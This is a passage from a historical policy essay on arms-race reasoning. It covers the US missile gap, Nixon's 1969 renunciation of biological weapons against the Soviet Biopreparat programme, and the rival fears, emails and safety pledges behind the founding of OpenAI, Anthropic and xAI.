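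The frame may have had more influence on the choice of remedy. If SAC's bombers were vulnerable, the United States needed weapons that could survive an attack, and Wohlstetter thought that comparing missile numbers missed the point. The Air Force agreed to disperse its bombers and keep some in the air, but it rejected hardened shelters as too expensive. Kaplan suspects that it was protecting its budget for aircraft. Talk of a missile gap helped people who wanted to buy missiles, because shelters could protect the bombers but would not close the gap.

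### Minuteman and Cuba

By the autumn of 1961 the United States had about 40 operational ICBMs and knew it was ahead, but it kept building. The Air Force had wanted several thousand Minuteman missiles, but Kennedy's government settled on 1,000, and the force reached that size in 1967. Soviet deployment levelled off between 1963 and 1965 at 209 launchers. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in a 1967 speech that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

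Belfield argues that the way the Americans revealed the truth also did damage. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, signalled in a speech that the United States knew there was no gap. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Germany four days earlier, and the Soviets took the speech as Kennedy's reply and a deliberate humiliation. Belfield thinks this may have convinced Soviet leaders that Kennedy was a reckless militarist, and so contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. He also treats the Soviet test of a bomb of at least 50 megatons on 30 October as a response to the speech, but Khrushchev had announced the test before Gilpatric spoke.

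Garthoff likewise traces the crisis to Soviet weakness. The Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, but according to the September 1961 estimate it had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, which could reach American cities from Cuba. The American lead therefore gave Khrushchev a motive for sending such missiles there. He also wanted to protect Cuba's communist government from an invasion. His own decision not to deploy the first Soviet ICBM in large numbers had contributed to this weakness.

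In December 1960 the Air Force had warned of a critical 24 months in which the Soviet Union might exploit its advantage and force the United States to choose between war and backing down. The crisis came within that period, but the Soviet Union was behind and backed down.

### Ellsberg, Belfield and the problem of hindsight

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, spent the summer of 1958 at RAND, working 70 hours a week on how to prevent a Soviet surprise attack. He and another young colleague turned down the generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect. In his memoir, which Belfield quotes, he recalls believing that the country was "in a desperate race with a powerful, totalitarian opponent".

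The new estimate undermined years of Ellsberg's work when he learned of it in 1961. He remembered it as giving the Soviets exactly four ICBMs. Belfield repeats that figure, and it also appears in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). The September estimate gave a range of 10 to 25 launchers, although later analysis put the number at four for mid-1961.

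Ellsberg concluded that Khrushchev had passed up his only chance to build a force that could disarm the United States, and so was probably not pursuing world conquest as Hitler had. This challenges both the forecast and claim 2, that the rival's success would be bad. The September estimate drew on the same facts but still held that the Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs and were waiting for a better missile. By 1970 the Soviet Union had 1,371 launchers, which fits the estimate's interpretation better, although Khrushchev had lost power by then.

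Belfield compares the missile gap to the fear of a German bomb. He argues that in both cases, some of the ablest people of their generation thought they were racing a totalitarian rival that had in fact decided not to race, and that they made the world more dangerous by racing. He worries that AI researchers will do the same, and advises them to make sure a rival is racing before they support a race. He estimates that the missile-gap alarm brought ICBMs forward by around five years. That seems too high, because the United States attempted an ICBM test in June 1957, before Sputnik, and the Soviet Union flew one successfully that August. The alarm more plausibly increased the number of missiles than sped up their invention.

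Commenters on the essay objected that hindsight makes the fears look less reasonable than they were, and that two false alarms don't show that people usually overestimate their rivals. The same agencies also greatly underestimated Soviet forces at times. Garthoff reports that in 1964 they forecast 400 to 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1970, at most about half the true number. Even during the missile gap, they expected about 250 launchers for the medium-range missiles aimed at Europe and Asia, and the Soviets eventually built 709. Belfield replied to the commenters that he was offering a cautionary tale, not trying to establish a general pattern. He also accepted that the American decisions of 1939 to 1942 and of about 1957 to 1959 were defensible at the time.

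The appeal to hindsight works better for 1957 than for 1960. In late 1957 the Soviet missile had just flown, and the Americans had few ways to find out how many more would follow. By August 1960 the agencies had seen less testing than they expected, and a review of about 95 suspected launch sites had confirmed only the test range. Two of the armed services had also told them that the forecasts were too high. Officials therefore had good reasons to doubt a forecast of 400 launchers, let alone 700. Uncertainty about the missile gap also cannot excuse continuing the build-up after September 1961, when the government knew it was ahead. Belfield found this continuation the most striking part of the episode.

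## The American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969

President Richard Nixon renounced germ warfare in November 1969. Within about two years, the Soviet leadership had approved a secret expansion of its own programme, which the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes as by far the largest ever. The Soviet Union built far more biological weapons than American officials knew, whereas during the missile gap it had built far fewer weapons than they feared. Claim 1, that the rival would build anyway, was therefore true, but many analysts still think that Nixon was right.

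### An arsenal with few uses

The American programme dated from the Second World War. According to the National Defense University's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a study by Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan, the army had made weapons from the lethal bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia. It also had three microbes that would make people ill but usually not kill them, two fungi for destroying wheat and rice, and two bacterial toxins. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of work had come to fruition.

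The arsenal was weaker than the list suggests. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), an October draft of the review that led to Nixon's decision, records only eight aircraft spray devices and no missiles for delivering germs. The whole programme cost about $35 million a year.

Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, had asked for the review in April 1969 because he expected criticism of chemical and biological weapons to grow. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and a series of accidents since early 1968 had added to public hostility.

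The reviewers had little basis for estimating *r*. They agreed that the Soviet Union had everything it needed to develop biological weapons, and a Czech defector had described Warsaw Pact plans to use them to stop an invasion. But they wrote that useful intelligence on Soviet production and stockpiles was "nonexistent". The case for ending the American program did not depend on the Soviet Union also stopping.

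National Security Council staff made that case in a summary for a meeting on 30 October. A small quantity of germs could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could reliably predict the effects or confine them to the target. Retaliating with germs would be slow, because the United States would have to recognise an outbreak as an attack, identify the attacker, deliver its own and wait for people to fall ill. In an all-out nuclear war, germs would probably be redundant. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility".

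*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) recounts how Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, gave studies to his former colleague Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, arguing that the weapons were very risky and of limited use. Meselson also worried that other countries would imitate the American program. A country with thousands of nuclear weapons gains little from a second way of killing whole cities, but biological weapons would give a poor country that ability for the first time. The interdepartmental group thought that any state with even a limited industrial base could acquire crude biological weapons cheaply, using published methods and existing pharmaceutical plants. If the United States perfected the weapons, weaker enemies could benefit from its research.

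The group's final report of 10 November, also called *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), gives the arguments for keeping lethal germs as well. They might deter other countries from using theirs, and they were a cheap hedge against technological surprise. Without factories and delivery equipment, the United States could not restore its capability within the likely warning time. (The draft put the time needed to start production from scratch at two to three years, compared with 30 days for the existing plant.)

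Only the Joint Chiefs of Staff seemed inclined to accept these arguments. The Pentagon was divided, and Laird's office recommended keeping only defensive research. Time's *Banning the Germs* nevertheless reported that the Pentagon had wanted to match the Soviet Union and that Nixon had rebuffed the generals. Nixon also saw a political gain in restraint. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Nixon's predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, couldn't have achieved it.

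On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced all lethal and incapacitating biological weapons. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) confined the programme to defence, but allowed the offensive research needed to work out what defences the country required. Nixon extended the ban to toxins in February 1970, and the military destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972.

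Under the same memorandum, the United States kept chemical weapons as a deterrent. Most American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union had between 175,000 and 275,000 tons of chemical agents, while the United States had about 30,000. Chemical weapons act quickly enough to use on a battlefield, and retaliating with them would force the enemy to fight in masks and protective clothing too. Officials heard about the same rival in the same review but gave up only biological weapons. This suggests that they cared more about what each weapon could do than about the prospect of falling behind, though the comparison is imperfect because they had better evidence about the Soviet chemical programme.

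### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in July 1969. The Soviet Union wanted to deal with chemical and biological weapons together, but accepted a separate treaty in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons.

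The convention has no inspectors. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, told Congress that the American and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site verification from the British draft. The 1969 reviewers, however, described that draft as providing for United Nations investigations of complaints but not for on-site verification. They also warned that the United States could not detect violations on its own. The 2026 proposals to limit AI raised the same problem in a different form.

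### Biopreparat

The Soviet programme began in 1928, and by the late 1960s it was struggling. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) cites a former weapons scientist who claimed that the military command had considered closing it. Many senior officers thought that nuclear weapons made biological weapons unnecessary, much as the American reviewers did. Soviet biology was also weak, because Stalin and Khrushchev had let the agronomist Trofim Lysenko suppress genetics for a generation.

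Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, and Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the Soviet biological weapons programme, saved it. Ovchinnikov wanted the Soviet Union to catch up with the West in genetic engineering, while Smirnov wanted the programme to continue. Some time between 1969 and 1971, the Soviet leadership approved a large new programme that would use genetic engineering to make germs better suited to war.

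Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, with the rest in the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Leitenberg puts the total at 40 to 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the plants were ready for a major war and could together have started producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* gives a figure of 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff for the whole Soviet effort.

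In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments first got a detailed insider account of the programme in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, director of one of its main research institutes, defected to Britain.

American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed Moscow to close the programme as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 under American pressure. That year Ken Alibek left for the United States after 17 years in Biopreparat. In *Biohazard*, he says he gave officials their first comprehensive picture of its work. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, three Russian military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

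### What Moscow believed about Washington

Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed former scientists from the secret laboratories for a history of the programme. All of them had been required to attend briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service, whose officers falsely claimed that the United States was still developing biological weapons and said that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. This was the "our rivals will build it" argument, with the United States as the rival.

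American agencies helped spread the falsehood. From 1965 the FBI and the army fed the Soviets misleading information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to report that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year.

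It is unclear how much damage the deception did. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history as suggesting that the deception may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that, judging from his interviews, it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true if the deception led the Soviets to make more anthrax in a programme they would have had anyway. Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception, but they date from at least 15 years after the decision, so the omission is only weak evidence that the deception had no effect.

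The CIA also kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's ban. A Senate committee exposed the stock in 1975. Wampler thinks revelations of this kind probably helped to motivate the Soviet programme, though this one came after the expansion had begun and so could only have strengthened suspicions the Soviets already had.

Some Soviet leaders probably knew that the American weapons programme was over. Zilinskas argues that the most senior intelligence officials must have seen this from raw reports, but had no obligation to tell the soldiers and civilians below them. Soviet military intelligence had often exaggerated American strength to win money for weapons. Ovchinnikov had a similar incentive. He is supposed to have said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas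 isn't sure that the quotation is genuine, but several scientists recalled that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in biological weapons and used them to gain influence and funding. The false belief that the American programme continued may have persuaded the people who did the work and given those who had proposed it a convenient argument.

Even an honest Soviet official would have found American restraint hard to confirm. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation visited former weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories, and its leader, the health minister, complained that the visit was superficial. A sceptic could suppose that the work had moved to universities and companies, where foreign visitors would not find it. This suspicion may have seemed more natural because the Soviet Union was hiding much of its own programme inside a nominally civilian organisation.

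### Why claim 1 did not settle the matter

The Soviet Union expanded its programme after the Americans stopped, so *r* was close to 1. But *q* was probably close to 1 too, because a real American programme would have made it even easier for Ovchinnikov and Smirnov to make their case. Continuing the American programme would therefore have done little to stop the Soviet one.

Claim 3 could still hold if American biological weapons had made Soviet ones less harmful by deterring their use. The reviewers thought that nuclear weapons already deterred it. Against a disguised attack, a biological arsenal would have been no more useful than a nuclear one, since neither can deter an attacker who expects to stay anonymous.

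Claim 4 was weak too. Sverdlovsk shows how badly an accident in such a programme could end. More years of American research would also have given the Soviets more to copy. Leitenberg finds that virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed work already discernible in the American programme before 1969. The Soviets had learned from two books by Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in the wartime American effort, and apparently from technical details of weapons that the Defense Department had carelessly published.

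Critics reply that the treaty left the West exposed. For about 17 years, between signing the convention and Pasechnik's defection, the Soviet Union could build weapons while nobody could check its compliance. Its bombers and their munitions could not have reached the continental United States, apart from Alaska, but they threatened NATO's forces in Europe. The United States had no working system for detecting a biological attack. The reviewers had also predicted that giving up offensive research would increase the risk of technological surprise. The Soviet attempt to engineer new strains was the kind of surprise they meant, although the Soviet stockpile in 1990 still consisted of unmodified strains. The New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* cites Yeltsin's admission as a reason to regard foreign governments' biological weapons as a continuing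 threat.

The critics are right that the West was exposed, but keeping American biological weapons would have done little to protect it. Troops in Europe needed vaccines, masks and alarms, and Nixon's order allowed work on all of them. The criticism applies better to the treaty that followed more than two years later, because a government that trusts a promise it can't check may spend too little on defences and intelligence.

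### What made abstaining easier

The United States gave up very little in 1969. Germ weapons had no commercial market, so no industry stood to lose customers, and the military already had nuclear weapons for the same targets. Nixon's decision also left American scientists free to develop vaccines and pioneer genetic engineering, the field in which Ovchinnikov feared the Soviet Union was falling behind.

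A country or company gives up more by holding back when a technology promises large profits or a decisive military advantage. If the Joint Chiefs had been able to show that biological weapons would win a war in Europe, the other agencies would have found it much harder to dismiss the Soviet programme as irrelevant. A company that avoids the dangers of a general-purpose AI system by not building it also gives up the product, because the same model can write software for customers and help an army plan an attack.

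## The founding of the leading AI companies

The founders of the leading AI companies had no existing product to lose. If they had decided not to build AI, they would have given up a future business and, as they saw it, any influence over how AI turned out. Lawsuits have since made many of their private emails public, so we can compare what they told each other about their rivals with what they told everyone else.

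### OpenAI and the fear of Google

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, an AI company that Demis Hassabis had co-founded four years earlier. The purchase, which gave DeepMind access to Google's money and computers, worried Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Tom's Hardware quotes a 2016 email in which he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

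On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk a short argument for building AI before a rival did. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the court copy. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a nonprofit. They announced OpenAI that December.

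The email states claim 1 and hints at claim 2, but it gives no reason why Google would be a worse owner and doesn't mention any danger that a second project might add. It also assumes that Google was on course to build AGI first, although nobody in 2015 knew how to build it. Ilya Sutskever, whom Musk had recruited from Google as OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in February 2016 that "we can't build AI today because we lack key ideas".

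Altman and Musk compared Google's position with a world in which no single company controlled AI, so they saw Google's lead as already a loss. Someone who accepted that lead as the starting point would have seen a new lab as a potential gain, and might have asked harder questions about the risks.

OpenAI's founders did consider regulation. In a June 2015 email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman proposed waiting until the lab was under way to release a letter calling for it. In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that publishing everything might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as AGI got closer, but that sharing everything was good for recruitment in the meantime, and Musk answered "Yup".

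Musk also gave a numerical estimate, which few people who make this argument have done. In February 2016 he guessed that within two or three years the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10%, though perhaps not 50%. He added that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. The officials who overestimated Soviet missiles thought the same, and Musk repeated their mistake of treating overreaction as almost harmless.

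### The fight over control

By 2017 OpenAI's founders thought they needed far more computing power than a nonprofit could afford. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000, and estimated that Google's main AI research group had about 100,000. That July Musk pointed to a second rival, China. He forwarded a news article about its AI plans to Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, and wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Musk called this another reason to change course, and Brockman replied with a path from a nonprofit to a for-profit company and then to a government project. Altman also used the Chinese threat that year in a pitch to American officials. But if China was going to steal whatever OpenAI developed, developing it faster would also help China get it sooner.

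The founders agreed on a for-profit company but not on who would run it. Musk wanted most of the shares, as well as initial control, which he said he would soon give up. On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him and Altman that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

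The same letter is the best evidence in these emails that self-interest affected the decisions. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had stopped them from objecting earlier. They told Altman that they didn't understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. Musk broke off the talks within ten minutes of the letter.

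In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to lead AI at Tesla, had suggested that Tesla absorb OpenAI and pay for its research, and Musk favoured the idea. He thought the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small even with Tesla's backing, but wrote that it "just isn't zero".

The episode fits prospect theory, which predicts that people who face a certain loss will take a long shot. It is weak evidence, though, because anyone would prefer a small chance of success to none, other things being equal, and the plan would have given OpenAI's technology to a company that Musk ran. Karpathy had also argued that a lab that can't keep up with Google but publishes its research may be helping Google "for free". This argument counts against claim 3.

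Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. In an email that December, he put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant at "0%. Not 1%" unless it changed dramatically. In the unredacted version on Tech Emails, he also wrote that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis" (Hassabis). He was right that OpenAI would need billions of dollars a year but wrong about whether it could raise them. OpenAI released ChatGPT four years after the email.

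Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's founding mission and profiting from it. In May 2026 a jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, so it never decided whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise (Michigan Public, 2026). The judge thought an appeal would be difficult (Fortune, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, Altman admitted in testimony to having "told the occasional lie", and Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk who later had children with him, did not back up Musk's account of the founding commitments. The founders' emails are better evidence than the testimony of what they believed, because they wrote them years before the lawsuit, although the two sides chose which ones to release.

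### Anthropic and the need for a frontier lab

Anthropic's founders led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI before leaving to start the company in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why they thought another lab was necessary, without naming a rival company. It warns that competitive races could lead "corporations or nations to deploy untrustworthy AI systems", but its main argument is that safety research requires large models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how these dangers and methods change as models grow. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it.

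The loss to be avoided was that the most careful researchers would be stuck studying systems "far behind the frontier". The reference point was a place at the frontier, which the founders had held at OpenAI. The argument in Altman's email required the new company to be first, but this one requires only that Anthropic be close enough to the front to do the research and that other companies use the results. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, finds it unpersuasive because the essay doesn't discuss whether other labs will pay attention, or the strong incentives that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would have to speed up.

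Anthropic had considered working only with smaller models but rejected the idea for the reasons above. It also acknowledged that safety research could accelerate dangerous technology. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but kept it for research, and began to release it only once other public systems had nearly caught up.

Anthropic has since made the argument about rivals more openly. A Hacker News commenter, kouteiheika, quotes a passage in which the company calls its position a "calculated bet". Anthropic expects somebody to build powerful AI whatever it does, so it would rather have careful companies among the leaders than "cede that ground" to developers who worry less about safety. Because a company can only cede ground it already holds, Anthropic was by then measuring losses from the position it had gained.

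### xAI and a second counterweight

Musk's next rival was OpenAI, which he had helped to found. In October 2022 he texted Altman that he was disturbed to see it valued at $20 billion after he had provided most of its early money, and called this "a bait and switch". He had wanted a nonprofit to balance Google (Fortune, 2023), and he complained that OpenAI had become a profit-seeking company under Microsoft's influence. He had lost both the mission and the money, compared with the OpenAI he thought he had funded.

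In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter asking all labs to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. By May he was buying chips for his own new lab, xAI. In an email about the finances of Twitter, which he owned, he called the chip purchases necessary and said that xAI would pay for them. He added that Twitter would benefit greatly when xAI's work improved its search and recommendations, so he had a commercial reason to build AI in addition to his fear of a rival.

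### Whether the founders created the race they feared

The table gives a rough count of American companies with a large lab working on general AI.

| New company | Main feared rival | Already competing | Total afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Google | Google, Facebook | 3 |
| Anthropic, 2021 | Less careful developers | Google, Facebook, OpenAI | 4 |
| xAI, 2023 | OpenAI and Google | Google, Meta (formerly Facebook), OpenAI, Anthropic | 5 |

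People who worried about leaving AI to somebody else founded OpenAI and Anthropic, which along with Google have the strongest public models in late 2026. Their position is stronger evidence of the argument's influence than the number of AI companies, which rises whenever anyone founds one.

The emails contain some direct evidence that OpenAI sped up its rival DeepMind. In December 2015 Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's new staff, and OpenAI raised their salaries by $100,000 just after the launch. Higher pay mostly moves researchers between employers, but it can also draw more people into the field. In July 2017 Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms directly in its research, as Karpathy would have expected.

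The clearest case came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google's managers declared a "code red", according to the *New York Times*. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the following February and merged its two main AI labs in April. These events don't show how much sooner powerful AI arrived because of this rivalry, since Google had already been increasing its spending on computing power and might have released a chatbot in 2024 anyway.

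OpenAI and Anthropic now appear to push each other in the same way. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

The founders reply that if they had stayed out, someone less careful would have taken their place. Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 is a small test of this claim. OpenAI released ChatGPT about seven months after Anthropic had trained Claude, so another company did take its place. But seven months is still a delay, and it might have been longer if other labs had also held back. OpenAI was also working to its own schedule, not responding to Claude's absence.

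A new lab may replace a careless one or just operate alongside it, depending on where its people and money would otherwise have gone. Hiring records could show whether Anthropic's staff would have worked on the same models at OpenAI or Google. If so, the founding mostly moved talent. Investors' records could show whether the money would have gone to another AI lab, and internal launch schedules could show whether companies brought releases forward when a rival was about to publish. Most of this evidence is private, although some of it can come out in court, as the Musk trial showed.

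How careful the labs are is easier to compare, and the results are mixed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with getting OpenAI and DeepMind to write safety frameworks, an idea that California and New York then put into law. That benefit depended on Anthropic's existence. xAI is a poor example for the founders' reply, because Musk did not replace a careless lab with a careful one by founding it. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade, along with DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, and ranked it seventh.

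### Promises to stop

OpenAI's founders knew that racing could be more dangerous than losing. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. Altman's original email had left out this point (claim 4).

OpenAI made this idea a promise in its charter, which Altman sent to Musk in draft that April. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the basic calculation, the clause covers the case in which *L* is small because the winning company would be a good one.

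OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is well intentioned, careful and close enough. A rival that is close enough is also the one OpenAI's investors would most want it to beat. When OpenAI announced a for-profit arm in 2019, it repeated that it would merge with a rival that met all three conditions, even if its investors got nothing, but it also began offering its first investors up to 100 times their money. OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic in late 2026.

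Anthropic made a different promise, one that did not depend on what anyone else did. In *Core views*, it had planned to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, made this plan a commitment. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company promised to pause development if the required safeguards weren't ready.

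Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the promise. Anthropic described a collective action problem. If a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time*, as quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". Like OpenAI's founders when they started their company, Anthropic acted on a forecast about its rivals.

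The new policy keeps two commitments to delay, and both depend on competitors. The commitments apply to models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
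| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| One or more competitors are careless | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other two, and Anthropic says this situation is likely. The second row becomes harder to satisfy as more companies join the race. If each competitor has an 80% chance of being careful, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are careful is 64% with two competitors but only 21% with seven. Every lab founded as a safer alternative therefore makes this promise less likely to apply.

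There is a good case for conditional promises, because rivals have more reason to agree to stop if a company will stop only when they do. Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises could work together. If Anthropic got close to AGI and OpenAI judged it trustworthy, OpenAI would stop competing. If nobody else was close, Anthropic would then have a clear lead and would have to delay until its model was safe. But each company would be judging the evidence about its own rival, and Anthropic requires "clear" or "strong" evidence before it has to slow down. The burden of proof therefore falls on those who doubt the threat from rivals, much as it did during the missile gap.

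On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accuses the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers' charges include dropping its pause commitments. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week.

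The pledges are weaker, but "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic explained the change in the introduction to the new policy and Kaplan defended it in the press. The statement also does not answer the founders' main argument, that other companies would build the same thing with less care. The signatories could hardly have agreed on an answer, because some want to halt AI development and others want to speed it up.

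A company that drops its promise to pause may still pause. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI had paused some of its own training earlier in the year. These decisions count in the companies' favour, but outsiders cannot rely on voluntary pauses.

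### Underspending as the greater risk

Large companies that already had AI labs made a similar argument about money. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors that the risk of investing too little in AI was much greater than the risk of investing too much. He said Google could find other uses for any surplus data centres. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but developing superintelligence too slowly would be worse.

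This can be a sound calculation. Suppose that overspending would cost a company $200 billion and that missing out would cost it $1,000 billion. If *p* is the chance that the technology arrives early enough to need the data centres, spending is better when

*p* × 1,000 > (1 − *p*) × 200

which holds whenever *p* is above one in six. A company needn't be loss-averse, or even think success likely, to go ahead. Most of the work is done by the $1,000 billion, and that figure depends on the reference point. Google had a search business to protect, so AI threatened something it already owned. Meta was trying to reach a position it had never held, and it is harder to see why failing to get there should count as a loss of the same kind.

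The calculation also applies to each company separately. If five companies each build enough for a market that can support three, two will lose their money even if all five reasoned well. The inequality also omits *d* × *D*, the expected harm from a disaster, most of which would fall on people who own no shares.

Spending has grown far beyond what OpenAI's founders imagined. In 2017, Sutskever thought the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. He reads the filing, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as presenting the choice to investors as a loss: Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to fall behind its rivals if it fails. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic will slow down only as part of the industry-wide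 pacing that Amodei had called for in September.

*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in November in the largest share offering ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. But other AI shares had been falling. Reuters reported that 5 November was the worst day for technology shares in a year, as investors worried about how companies were financing AI and whether it would be profitable, and that the main index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. The Bank of England warned later that month that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

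Pichai and Zuckerberg may still have been right, since a bet can be worth making and still lose, and prices may recover. But the fall makes their argument riskier to repeat. Shareholders bear the cost when a company builds too much with its own profits, but if it borrowed the money, lenders may bear part of the cost too. A company with debts to repay will also find it harder to slow down, even if its rivals offer to do the same.

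## National AI strategies in the United States and China

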